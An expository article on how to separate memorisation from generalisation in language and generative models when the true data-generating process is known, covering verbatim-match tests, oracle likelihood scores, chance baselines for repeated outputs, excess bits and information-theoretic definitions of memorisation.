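# Measuring memorisation when the true data distribution is known

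## Why does it help to know where the training data came from?

A generative model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, learns from a collection of examples (sentences or pictures, for instance) and produces new ones of the same kind. During training it picks up information about the particular examples, which researchers call memorisation, and about the process that produced them, which is generalisation. Generalisation helps the model equally on examples it never saw. Either can make the model reproduce a training example exactly, so someone who sees only the output often cannot tell which was responsible.

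### What a verbatim match leaves open

The usual test for memorisation looks at a model's output. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave language models the opening of a string from their training data. They counted the rest as extractable if the model, choosing the most probable token at each step, produced the next 50 tokens exactly. This test gives sensible results for a stranger's phone number but not for arithmetic. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training line that asks for 2^100 and includes the 31-digit answer. A model that can do the sum will print those digits whether or not it stored the line. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give a simpler example,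 a model that counts from 1 to 1,000.

Real corpora also contain text of this sort. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the strings reproduced by Pythia, a family of open models, and uses the term "reconstruction" for sequences that repeat or count upwards. A model that has learned the pattern can complete these perfectly without having seen them. In a control run by Carlini and colleagues, GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, completed 40% of test strings from its own training corpus. GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on a different corpus, completed about 6% of the same strings, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Most of GPT-Neo's matches therefore depended on its training data. The 40% does not estimate the rate for the whole corpus, because the test set deliberately over-represented duplicated strings.

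How many matches come from generalisation rather than memorisation depends on the set-up. Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of deduplicated web text. As the sets grew, the rate at which the models completed training strings fell until it nearly equalled the rate for unseen strings, and the researchers attributed all the remaining matches to generalisation. Short targets are especially misleading. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages it had never seen about 24% as often as endings from its training data. They also tested a method that searches for any prompt, however odd, that makes a model produce a target sentence. It worked just as well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made long after the model's training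 had ended as on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky.

The opposite mistake is to credit generalisation too quickly. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. But for every one of these that they looked up, the data still contained a near-duplicate that the deletion had missed. A much stricter filter, which removed any passage sharing even five consecutive tokens with a target, reduced the share completed to about 1%, and more of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

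Whether a model memorised an output or inferred it matters for privacy, copyright and the evaluation of models. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes a model whose training documents state that one person is a student of another, and that the other is a professor at a certain university. The model may correctly say where the student studies, although no document does. The student could not fix this by asking the developer to delete the sentence that states it, because the training data contains no such sentence.

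In copyright disputes, text that matches a work is used as evidence that the model holds a copy of it. Cooper (2026) wrote *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* after prospective plaintiffs had asked about a study of copyrighted books. The study's headline measure counts matches as short as five words, while the customary minimum is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. Any competent model of English could produce a phrase like "two cups on the table", whether or not it had memorised the book.

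A model that had only stored its training examples would score very well when evaluated on them but be useless on anything new. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats separating recall from creation as a precondition for knowing when to trust a model's output.

### A language of 1,024 strings

Much of the difficulty in measuring memorisation comes from not knowing how probable a string was to begin with. A researcher who writes the data-generating process knows this probability. For example, in an invented language, every string might consist of ten fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, followed by the same ten symbols again. The language has 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely strings. This known distribution is the *true process*, p, and it gives each string x in the language the probability p(x) = 1/1,024. If 64 different strings form the training sample, the other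 960 are *held-out examples*, which the process can produce but which were not used in training. The *model*, q, is the result of training, and q(x) is the probability it gives to x.

A language model arrives at q(x) token by token. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, in view of the tokens so far, and the probability of the whole string is the product:

q(x) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

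The same rule holds for the true process. Each of its first ten symbols has probability 1/2, and each of the last ten has probability 1 because the copying rule determines it. The product of these probabilities is 1/1,024.

Products of many probabilities soon become tiny, so researchers take logarithms. The *code length* of a string is minus log2 of its probability, measured in bits. A string with probability 1/1,024 has a code length of 10 bits, and one half as probable has a code length of 11. Apart from rounding, this is the length of the message needed to identify the string to someone who has the same distribution. More probable strings have shorter codes. The *entropy* of a distribution p is the average code length, under p, of the strings that p produces. If p produces 1,024 equally likely strings, its entropy is 10 bits. One flip of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy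 of only 0.29 bits.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of q from p measures the cost of using the wrong distribution. It is the average number of extra bits per string, over strings drawn from p, when the code comes from q instead of p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log2 [p(x) / q(x)]

A model that treated all twenty symbols as coin flips would have a loss of 20 bits on each string, 10 of them from divergence. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) explain in *Unraveling Syntax* that a model's expected loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the entropy plus the KL divergence. The divergence is never negative, so no model can average below 10 bits on fresh strings from this language, though it can on the 64 training strings.

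Two hypothetical models mark the extremes. An *ideal memoriser* stores only the 64 training strings. It gives each one probability 1/64, a code length of 6 bits, and every other string probability zero. An *ideal generaliser* encodes the rule but nothing about the sample, so q equals p and every string has a code length of 10 bits. Trained models usually fall between the two, like the equal mixture in the last row below.

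| Model | Bits per training string | Bits per held-out string | KL divergence from p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent coin flips | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Ideal generaliser | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ideal memoriser | 6 | infinite | infinite |
| Equal mixture of generaliser and memoriser | 6.9 | 11 | 0.74 |

Both models score 64 out of 64 on the verbatim test, which gives them the first ten symbols of each training string and checks whether they produce the other ten. The memoriser can recall the right ending because no two of its strings begin with the same ten symbols, while the generaliser copies the ten it was given.

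Held-out strings distinguish the generaliser, which completes all 960, from the memoriser, which completes none. But code lengths distinguish them using the training strings alone. The memoriser encodes each training string in 6 bits, 4 fewer than the rule can account for, and knowing the true process lets a researcher count these *excess bits*. The figure of 6 would not show memorisation by itself. If the true process had been a list of exactly those 64 strings, a model that knew the process perfectly would also need 6 bits per string, and none of its knowledge would count as memorisation.

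Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on a larger language that follows the same logic. It has 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every string contains one token from each category, with five in a fixed order and the sixth at either the beginning or the end. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 60 tokens needs 35.44 bits for a string. A model that captures the grammar but retains nothing specific to the training sample needs 20.93 bits for every string in the language. Wang and colleagues attribute any further saving on the training strings to information about those particular strings.

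### Processes with known probabilities

Uniform random strings are the simplest choice. Each token is drawn independently from the vocabulary, with all tokens equally likely. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries log2 2,048 = 11 bits and each string carries 704 bits. In general, N strings of S tokens over a vocabulary of V tokens carry exactly N × S × log2 V bits. The strings have no pattern to learn, so a model that encodes its training strings in fewer bits than this must have stored something about them.

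Probabilistic grammars add structure and keep the probabilities exact. The simplest kind is the probabilistic finite-state automaton, a set of states with a probability on each move between them. In an example from *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (Borenstein, Svete and colleagues, 2024), the automaton generates the string *abab* through moves with probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, then stops with probability 0.3. The string's probability is the product of these, about 0.011, which gives a code length of about 6.5 bits. If several paths lead to the same string, their probabilities add. Dynamic programming, which computes a large sum by reusing the results for its parts, gives the automaton's entropy exactly. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) also splits the KL divergence between an automaton and a trained model into contributions from individual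 states, symbols or transitions, which shows where in the grammar the model's errors occur.

Context-free grammars also allow nesting. A symbol expands into other symbols, which expand in turn until only tokens remain, and each expansion has a probability. In one grammar that Ghosh and colleagues use, nearly every symbol has a common expansion with probability 0.95 and a rare one with probability 0.05. When a string has only one derivation, each common choice adds 0.07 bits to its code length and each rare choice adds 4.32 bits. An experimenter can make the language more or less predictable by changing the two probabilities.

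None of this looks much like prose, whose true distribution nobody knows. To get closer to it, some researchers freeze a language model and treat it as the source of the data. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used a network with random weights. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences of web text and sampled from that. Its sentences read like English, and each has an exact log-probability, such as −17.4 for "so what's going to happen?" and −41.5 for a longer one about fisheries in a financial crisis. But whatever the source model memorised from its own training text becomes part of the true distribution, so a second model that learns those phrases counts as generalising.

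We can compute the exact probability that a frozen model gives any one string, but in practice we can't compute its exact entropy, because that requires a sum over every possible string. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that exact KL divergence between two language models has the same problem, so researchers estimate it from samples. Even with automata, Borenstein and colleagues could compute only the entropy exactly. They estimated the trained model's average code length from sampled strings, then subtracted the entropy to estimate the KL divergence.

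For images and other continuous data, a convenient process is the Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. Its formula gives the exact density at every point, even after adding Gaussian noise, because the result is another Gaussian mixture. An experimenter can therefore check a diffusion model, which learns to remove such noise, against the exact answer at every noise level. The entropy of a mixture has no general closed formula, so it too needs numerical estimation. A density also differs from a probability in that it can exceed 1. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 peaks at a density of about 4, and minus log2 of that is about −2 "bits". A code length makes sense only once the experimenter has fixed how finely to measure x.

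## What does an output's probability under the true process show by itself?

The simplest way to use a known process is to sample strings from the trained model and compute how probable each one is under the process. This is a good measure of whether the outputs are plausible, but it can't detect memorisation, because a copied training string is as plausible as a new one.

### Scoring outputs with the true process

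Yu and colleagues used such a score to test SeqGAN, a text generator that learns by trying to fool a second network, whose job is to tell generated text from real data. Their true process, which they called the oracle, was an LSTM (a kind of recurrent neural network) with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. They sampled 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens from it and trained models on these. Then they drew 100,000 sequences from each model and averaged the negative log-likelihood (NLL) that the oracle gave them:

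NLL_oracle = −E_{x∼q} [log p(x)] = −E_{x∼q} [Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

The symbol E_{x∼q} means an average over strings drawn from the model, so the score is the average code length of the model's outputs under the true process, and lower is better. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training minimises the same expression with p and q exchanged, which is the average code length of real data under the model. Yu and colleagues reasoned that people judge a generator by reading what it writes, and that the oracle could stand in for a reader who knows the language perfectly. They called the score "a perfect evaluation metric". Random tokens scored 10.310, an LSTM with ordinary training 9.038 and SeqGAN 8.736. These figures look like averages per token in natural logarithms, although the formula sums over all the tokens in a string.

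### Why copies score as well as new strings

The formula does not use the training set. In the 1,024-string language, every valid string has a true code length of 10 bits, so any model that produces only valid strings scores 10. This includes the ideal generaliser, the ideal memoriser and a model that repeats one valid string.

Processes with unequal probabilities have the same problem. The training strings are draws from p, so their expected code length under p is the entropy of p. Outputs from a model that has learned p perfectly have the same expected code length. A program that prints training strings at random will therefore match that model's score, apart from sampling variation in the training set.

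*Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (2017) introduced LeakGAN, a successor to SeqGAN, and built its oracle the same way. It also scored the oracle's own samples, as an upper bound on performance. For 20-token sequences, these averaged 5.750, against 7.038 for LeakGAN and 8.736 for SeqGAN (lower is better). A lookup table of the 10,000 training sequences would also have scored about 5.75, better than every trained model in the comparison. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) had already pointed out that a table storing enough training images produces convincing samples but predicts unseen images badly.

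The score also splits into two parts:

−E_{x∼q} [log2 p(x)] = H(q) + D(q‖p)

Here H(q) is the entropy of the model, and D(q‖p) is the KL divergence with p and q in the opposite roles from before. H(q) is 10 bits and D(q‖p) is 0 bits for the ideal generaliser, compared with 6 and 4 bits for the ideal memoriser. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) describes the oracle score as a KL divergence that ignores the variety of the outputs. Strictly, D(q‖p) does take account of variety, but the oracle score adds the entropy back, so both models score 10 bits. The 4 bits of entropy that the memoriser lacks are its excess bits, and calculating them requires q(x) as well as p(x).

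### Beating the truth by repeating one sequence

A model can lower its score by reducing its entropy, without learning anything more about the process. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) did this in *Language GANs Falling Short* by changing the sampling temperature. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every candidate token, and the sampler divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already most likely. Near zero, the sampler almost always picks the most likely token.

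At temperature 1, an LSTM with ordinary training had an NLL_oracle of 9.40, worse than all four competing models in the table, the best of which scored 6.91. At temperature 0.4 it scored 5.50, and at 0.001, where it produced a single sequence again and again, it scored 4.58. Both of these lower-temperature scores are better than the 5.75 of the oracle's own samples in the LeakGAN paper, though the two oracles may have had different random weights. A perfect copy of p scores exactly the entropy of p, so a score below that can't come from learning the process more accurately and must mean that the model's outputs are less varied than the real data.

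Caccia and colleagues called the oracle score "entirely blind to diversity" and paired it with a second score, NLL_test:

NLL_test = −E_{x∼p} [log q(x)]

NLL_test is the average code length of held-out examples under the model. It is very large for a model that produces only one sequence, because such a model gives almost no probability to anything else. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *CoT*, computed it on an extra batch drawn from the oracle, and the ranking of models changed. SeqGAN had a better NLL_oracle than ordinary training (8.68 against 9.08) but a worse NLL_test (10.10 against 8.97). When Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature and plotted both scores, ordinary training beat the adversarial models at every level of diversity they compared. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports both scores and their sum.

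Lu and colleagues' results for ordinary training also contain a hint of overfitting. The model's NLL_test fell to a low of 7.60, then rose to 8.97 by the end. NLL_oracle was 9.43 when the sum of the two scores was lowest, but the table's main column gives 9.08. If the 9.08 comes from later in training, as seems likely, then the oracle score was improving while the model got worse at predicting new strings.

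NLL_test is infinite for the ideal memoriser, but it doesn't measure memorisation specifically. A model that gave all its probability to 64 valid strings it had never seen would also have an infinite NLL_test, although it had copied nothing. Conversely, the equal mixture of generaliser and memoriser has an NLL_test of 11 bits per held-out string, only one more than the ideal, although about half its outputs are copies. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* proposes a symmetric measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, which uses p and q together. This distance is 2 bits for both the ideal memoriser and the model with 64 unseen strings, because its formula doesn't use the training set either.

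### How many repeats to expect by chance

The true probability shows whether an output is ill-formed. In the 1,024-string language, p(x) is zero for any string whose second half doesn't copy the first. The same check works for grammars in general, though it can take some computation. When the true process is a neural network, as in SeqGAN's test, every sequence has a probability above zero, so the experimenter has to choose a cut-off for what counts as ill-formed.

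Knowing p also makes it possible to say how many training strings a model would reproduce by luck. Let T be the set of distinct training strings and p(T) the sum of their true probabilities. If a model has learned p exactly and stored nothing else, each output lands in T with probability p(T). Among M outputs, the expected number of repeats is

M × p(T)

In the 1,024-string language, 1,000 outputs should include, on average, 1,000 × 64/1,024 = 62.5 repeats of training strings by chance. The standard deviation is about 8, so 55 or 70 repeats would not be unusual. The equal mixture copies from its training set half the time and follows the rule the other half, when it still produces a training string one time in sixteen. Its expected number of repeats is 1,000 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0625), or about 531, far more than chance would produce.

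The baseline can be much higher when some strings are common. If the process is ten flips of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, all heads has a probability of about 0.6. A perfect model will output that string around 600 times in 1,000, and the string will almost certainly be in the training set. Morris and colleagues used strings at the other extreme, each made of 704 random bits. With a million of these in training and a million outputs, the expected number of chance repeats is about 10^−200, so even one repeat is strong evidence of memorisation.

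Some experiments fall in between, and there the baseline matters. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) trained diffusion models on a small grammar and sorted 1,024 outputs at each checkpoint by whether they broke the rules and whether they copied a training string. The grammar has 16 × 4^7 = 262,144 equally likely strings. With 256 training strings, an average of one output in each batch of 1,024 would match a training string by chance. With 16,384 training strings, the average would be 64, so a copying rate of about 6% would not be evidence of memorisation.

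A much larger example comes from chemistry, where the database GDB-13 lists 975,820,187 small molecules. In *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models* (2019), Arús-Pous, Blaschke and colleagues treated a uniform draw from this database as the true process, which gives each molecule a code length of 20.7 in natural-log units, or about 30 bits. They trained a recurrent network on a random million of the molecules, written as text, and sampled 2 billion strings from it at intervals during training. A perfect model would produce each training molecule about twice in such a sample, or roughly 2 million copies in total. Without this calculation, that count could be mistaken for evidence of memorisation.

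The share of the network's outputs that belonged to GDB-13 rose throughout training, so judged by validity alone, the model kept improving. But the number of different GDB-13 molecules in each sample peaked at 69.2% of the database after 90 passes through the training data, then fell as the model produced its training molecules more and more often. Arús-Pous and colleagues compared this coverage with that of an ideal uniform model, which gives each of n molecules probability 1/n. In k draws, such a model should cover a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k of the molecules, which here is 87.1%.

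*Randomized SMILES strings improve the quality of molecular generative models* splits the comparison into separate ratios, including "closedness" (the share of outputs that belong to the database) and "completeness" (the coverage divided by the ideal coverage). In the 1,024-string language, 1,000 draws from an ideal model cover about 639 strings. The ideal memoriser covers at most 64, so it has perfect closedness but a completeness of 0.10.

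Variety is a less sensitive test when the language is very large. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on a grammar that probably has more than 2^270 strings, and tested whether the models had merely memorised a small subset. The estimated entropy of the models' outputs was between 269 and 275 bits, compared with 268 for the grammar. A stored list can't explain this, since even a billion strings picked at random have an entropy of only 30 bits. However, a model that copied from such a list 1% of the time would lose only about 2 bits of entropy, which is less than the spread of the estimates. Counting the copies would reveal the problem, because there would be about 10 in 1,000 outputs and none would be expected by chance.

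### Sorting the outputs

The chance baseline assumes that q equals p, but trained models differ from p for reasons besides memorisation. If a fifth of the outputs are ill-formed, fewer can match a training string by chance, so the baseline should use only the valid ones. A low temperature increases chance matches by concentrating the outputs on common strings, which are more likely to be in the training set. Repeats can then exceed M × p(T) even if the model has stored no particular example. One check is to draw a second set from the process, the same size as the training set, and count matches with each. A model that merely favours common strings should match both sets at similar rates, while a model that has memorised will match its training set far more often. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) argues that audits of image generators, where copying is judged by distance,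 also need a baseline for what a model would produce without memorising.

A sample of outputs can also miss memorisation. Suppose training has raised the probability of a 704-bit random string from 2^−704 to one in a million. A sample of 1,000 outputs will still almost certainly not include the string.

With these cautions, p and the training set are enough to sort a model's outputs. The table gives the expected counts among 1,000 outputs in the 1,024-string language.

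| Model | Average true code length (bits) | Ill-formed | New and valid | Repeats of training strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent coin flips | infinite | 999 | 1 | 0 |
| Ideal generaliser | 10 | 0 | 937.5 | 62.5 (chance rate) |
| Ideal memoriser | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 (above chance) |
| Equal mixture | 10 | 0 | 469 | 531 (above chance) |

An individual output can be ill-formed, new and valid, or a repeat. Judging whether repeats occur at the chance rate or more often requires the whole sample. Of the mixture's 531 repeats, about 500 come from its stored list and 31 from following the rule, but it is impossible to tell which are which from the strings alone.

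## How does comparing the model's probability with the true one reveal memorisation?

Counting repeats requires only a sample of the model's outputs, but the sample can miss a stored string. Computing q(x) as well gives a much more sensitive test. If training has raised the probability of a random 704-bit string to one in a million, a single pass through the model will show that the string's code length is 20 bits instead of 704.

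### Counting excess bits

The excess bits of a string are the number of bits by which its code is shorter under the model than under the true process:

excess(x) = log2 q(x) − log2 p(x) = log2 [q(x) / p(x)]

A string with 3 excess bits is 2^3 = 8 times as probable under the model as under the process. Zero excess bits means the two probabilities are equal, and a negative value means the model gives the string a lower probability than the process does.

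In the 1,024-string language, a training string gets probability from both halves of the equal mixture, the stored list and the copying rule:

q(x) = 0.5 × 1/64 + 0.5 × 1/1,024 = 8.5/1,024

The model gives a training string a probability of 8.5/1,024, so its code length is 6.91 bits instead of the 10 bits it has under the true distribution, and its excess is log2 8.5 = 3.09 bits. A held-out string gets a probability of only 0.5/1,024, so its code length is 11 bits and its excess is −1 bit. The model's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so it can only give training strings extra probability by giving other strings less.

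Both p(x) and q(x) are products of per-token probabilities, so the excess is a sum of per-token terms that shows how much each part of a string contributes. In this language, the whole excess comes from the first ten symbols, because p and q both give probability 1 to the last ten. The verbatim test checks only the last ten, so it can't detect any of the excess.

### How often chance produces a high score

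A trained model never matches the true process perfectly, so it will give some strings too much probability by accident. However, there is a limit on how often this can happen. Suppose a researcher draws x from p independently of the model, so that x had no influence on training. Then, for any positive K,

P(excess(x) ≥ K) ≤ 2^−K

The statistician Peter Grünwald calls this the *no-hypercompression inequality*. To prove it, take the ratio q(x)/p(x) and average it over draws from p:

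E_{x∼p} [q(x)/p(x)] = Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) ≤ 1

The sums run over the strings that p can produce. The total can be below 1 because the model may assign some probability to ill-formed strings. Markov's inequality then limits how often the ratio can be large. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, the probability that it is at least c is at most 1/c, since otherwise those cases alone would bring the average above 1. A string with K or more excess bits has a ratio of at least 2^K, so the probability of drawing one is at most 2^−K.

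The proof assumes nothing about the model except that its probabilities sum to at most 1. Dębowski (2009) credits the inequality to Barron in *The Redundancy of a Computable Code on a Noncomputable Distribution*. He gives the same argument for any prefix code (one in which no codeword is the beginning of another), even one that no computer could implement.

For fair coin flips, simple counting gives the same result. Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that at most two sequences can have a one-bit codeword, at most four a two-bit codeword, and so on, so few sequences can have short codewords. The chance of compressing a random sequence by more than 20 bits is therefore less than one in a million. This holds only if the code is chosen before seeing the data, because anyone who has seen a sequence can design a code that gives it a one-bit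 codeword.

A trained model is a code fitted to its training data. If it shortens a random string by 100 bits, either an event with probability below 2^−100 has occurred or the model is not independent of the string. Such dependence usually arises because the string, or a copy of it, was in the training data.

The ideal memoriser reaches the bound exactly. A fresh draw from p is one of its 64 strings with probability 1/16, or 2^−4, and such a draw has 4 excess bits. For the equal mixture, the bound at 3.09 bits is 1/8.5, or about 12%, while the actual probability is again 1/16, or about 6%.

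### Testing a million strings

A threshold of 20 bits is strict for one string but not for a million, because about one string might reach it by chance. Among M strings, the expected number that reach K excess bits by chance is at most M × 2^−K, and the probability that any of them does is no higher than this. To keep that probability below a chosen level α, a researcher can set

K = log2 (M/α)

With a million strings and α = 1%, K is log2 of 100 million, or 26.6 bits, so a threshold of 27 bits is enough. A billion strings would need a threshold of 37 bits. The strings don't have to be independent of one another, as long as each is independent of the model when there is no memorisation.

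Short strings can't pass this test because q(x) is at most 1, so the excess can't exceed the true code length, which is only 10 bits in the 1,024-string language. A molecule in the GDB-13 database has a true code length of about 30 bits. To pass a 27-bit threshold, it would need more than a tenth of the model's total probability, and only a few molecules could have that much at once.

A single short string can't provide strong evidence of memorisation, but the excess bits of many strings can be added together. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the strings in a list gives a probability distribution over lists, so the inequality also applies to the total. For the equal mixture, the 64 training strings have a total excess of 64 × 3.09 = 198 bits. Because the training strings are all different, the list is slightly more probable than it would be under 64 independent draws. Correcting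 for this lowers the total to about 195 bits, and the chance of reaching that total without memorisation is at most 2^−195.

### A ceiling on average excess

The model's limited probability also limits how much it can favour its training data. Let x₁ to x_N be N different training strings. Their probabilities sum to at most 1, so they average at most 1/N. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality), which gives

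(1/N) Σ log2 q(xᵢ) ≤ log2 [(1/N) Σ q(xᵢ)] ≤ −log2 N

The mean code length of the training strings is therefore at least log2 N bits, regardless of the model's size or training time. Their mean excess is at most their mean true code length minus log2 N. In the small language this limit is 10 − 6 = 4 bits, which the ideal memoriser achieves. One string can have more than 4 excess bits, but only if others have fewer. If a model produced the same training string every time, that string would have 10 excess bits and the other 63 would have infinite code lengths.

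The ceiling falls as the training set covers more of the language. It is 1 bit with 512 of the 1,024 strings in training and zero with all 1,024. A list of all the strings describes the same distribution as the rule, so nothing is left to memorise beyond the process. The grammar that Wang and colleagues used for their 20.93-bit baseline has two million strings, so training on 200,000 of them would limit the mean excess to log2 10, or 3.3 bits.

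The maximum mean excess hardly matters for long random strings, since a million different 704-bit strings could have a mean excess of 684 bits. Because the maximum varies so much, raw excess bits are hard to compare across experiments. An average of 3.09 bits is 77% of the maximum in the small language but a negligible fraction for the random strings. If the training data contains duplicates, the minimum mean code length is lower than log2 N and equals the entropy of the distribution obtained by picking a training example at random.

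### Strings selected by the model

The no-hypercompression inequality applies only to candidate strings that the researcher fixes in advance, not to strings chosen because the model produced them. For example, a model could learn the copying rule but only ever produce strings beginning with 0. It would give 512 strings a probability of 1/512 each and the other 512 a probability of zero. Every string it produced would have a code length of 9 bits, and so 1 excess bit, even though the model hadn't memorised anything.

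This is consistent with the inequality, because a fresh draw from p begins with 0 half the time, and 2^−1 is one half. But the model's own outputs begin with 0 every time. The average excess of a model's outputs is

E_{x∼q} log2 [q(x)/p(x)] = D(q‖p)

This KL divergence is positive whenever q differs from p, so the outputs of any imperfect model have excess bits on average, whatever is wrong with it. If a model collapsed and only repeated one 704-bit string, that string would have 704 excess bits even if it was never in the training data.

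As with repeats, the remedy is to compare the training strings with an equal number of held-out strings drawn from p, this time choosing both sets before looking at any outputs. Under the model that always starts with 0, about half the strings in each set have 1 excess bit and the rest have infinite code lengths. The equal mixture gives 3.09 excess bits to every training string and −1 to every held-out string.

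Even when the candidates are fixed in advance, excess bits on the training set don't have to come from stored strings. If the process is a fair coin but 52% of the flips in the training data are heads, a model that learns a 52% chance of heads will give that data slightly more probability than the true process does. In large samples, fitting a parameter by maximum likelihood gains about 0.72 bits on average over the entire training set, so fitting a thousand parameters would gain about 720 bits. These bits are information about the sample that the process doesn't explain, so they count as memorisation, but nobody could use them to recover a particular string. Hundreds of excess bits on each of a few strings are much better evidence of stored text than a thousandth of a bit on every string.

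### Information about a training set

Excess bits describe one string at a time. For a whole training set, Morris and colleagues give a definition in terms of entropy. They published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, where the paper's title became *How much can language models memorize?*. The definition involves the true process Θ, the training set X drawn from it and the trained model Θ̂, all treated as random variables:

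I([X|Θ], Θ̂) = H(X|Θ) − H(X|Θ, Θ̂)

The term H(X|Θ) is the uncertainty about the training set X for someone who knows the process Θ, and H(X|Θ, Θ̂) is the uncertainty that remains once that person also has the model Θ̂. The difference is the information the model adds about the training set, which Morris and colleagues call "unintended memorization".

In the small language, someone who knows the copying rule and that the training set contains 64 different strings still needs about 341 bits to identify the set, not counting the order of the strings. The ideal memoriser reveals the set completely, so all of these 341 bits are unintended memorisation, while the ideal generaliser reveals nothing about the set and has 0 bits of unintended memorisation.

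The formula has to condition on Θ, because otherwise it would give I(X, Θ̂), all the information that the model and the training set share. The ideal generaliser would then score highly, because someone who didn't know the copying rule could learn it from the model and save 10 bits on every training string. They would also save 10 bits on every held-out string. Morris and colleagues subtract unintended memorisation from I(X, Θ̂) and call the remainder generalisation.

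They also prove that, when the training examples X₁ to X_N are independent draws,

Σ I([Xᵢ|Θ], Θ̂) ≤ I([X|Θ], Θ̂) ≤ H(Θ̂)

So the information about the individual examples can't add up to more than the information about the whole set, which can't exceed the information in the model, H(Θ̂). Summing over examples therefore gives a lower bound on the information about the set. The ideal memoriser has 4 excess bits on each of 64 strings, or 256 in total, which is 85 fewer than the 341 it holds about the set. Most of the difference arises because coding each string separately ignores the fact that no string occurs twice. The upper limit, H(Θ̂), lets us define a model's capacity, which Morris and colleagues estimate at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

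### Why memorisation can be necessary

Morris and colleagues took the Shannon version of their measure from earlier work in learning theory. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) used the information a model holds about its training data, given the true distribution, to study whether models could be accurate without holding that information. They constructed variants of two ordinary tasks, predicting the next symbol and assigning points to clusters, in which every sufficiently accurate training algorithm must encode nearly all the information in a large subset of its examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. The result holds for any class of models, even when an example contains far more bits than there are examples in the sample.

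*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) studies the same quantity, which it calls "excess data memorization", in a simpler setting. Half the test points come from a hidden cluster, and the other half from a "null" distribution, the average over all the clusters that could have been chosen. The model has to classify each point as one or the other. Both kinds look the same to anyone who doesn't know the cluster, so the model can only compare each point with what it has retained about the training points. When there are very few training points, it can't separate the features of the cluster from those peculiar to each example. According to *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026), this line of work shows that more data can gradually reduce the amount a model has to memorise.

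These results make it hard to treat every bit of memorisation as a defect in training. They also concern information stored in the trained model, which may not affect its outputs. Suppose someone took the ideal generaliser and wrote the 64 training strings into the last digits of its weights, where they had no effect on its probabilities. By the entropy definition, the model would hold 341 bits about its training set, but every string would have zero excess bits. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* makes the related point that whether memorisation is avoidable depends heavily on how one defines it and how the learned model is represented. Randomly compressing a model can sometimes remove memorisation that was unavoidable in its original form.

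### From random variables to a single string

Entropy is an average over everything that could have happened, and a researcher usually has one training set and one model. Morris and colleagues therefore give another version of their definition, based on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. K(x|θ) is the length of the shortest program that can also consult θ, a description of the true process. With θ̂ for the trained model, the memorisation of a single example is

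K(x|θ) − K(x|θ, θ̂)

This is how many fewer bits someone who already has the process needs to describe an example when they also have the model. Morris and colleagues show that its average over random draws matches the Shannon version for one example, up to a constant.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so both terms have to be estimated. For K(x|θ), the natural choice is the true code length, −log2 p(x), and Dębowski explains why. A program can rebuild x from its codeword under p, so the shortest program is never longer than that codeword by more than a constant. On average over draws from p, it also can't be shorter than the true code length. Individual strings can be exceptions, such as a random draw that happens to be one token repeated 64 times, which has a true code length of 704 bits but a very short program. The no-hypercompression inequality limits how often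 this happens. The shortest program is itself a code, so the probability that it is at least k bits shorter than the true code length is at most 2^−k.

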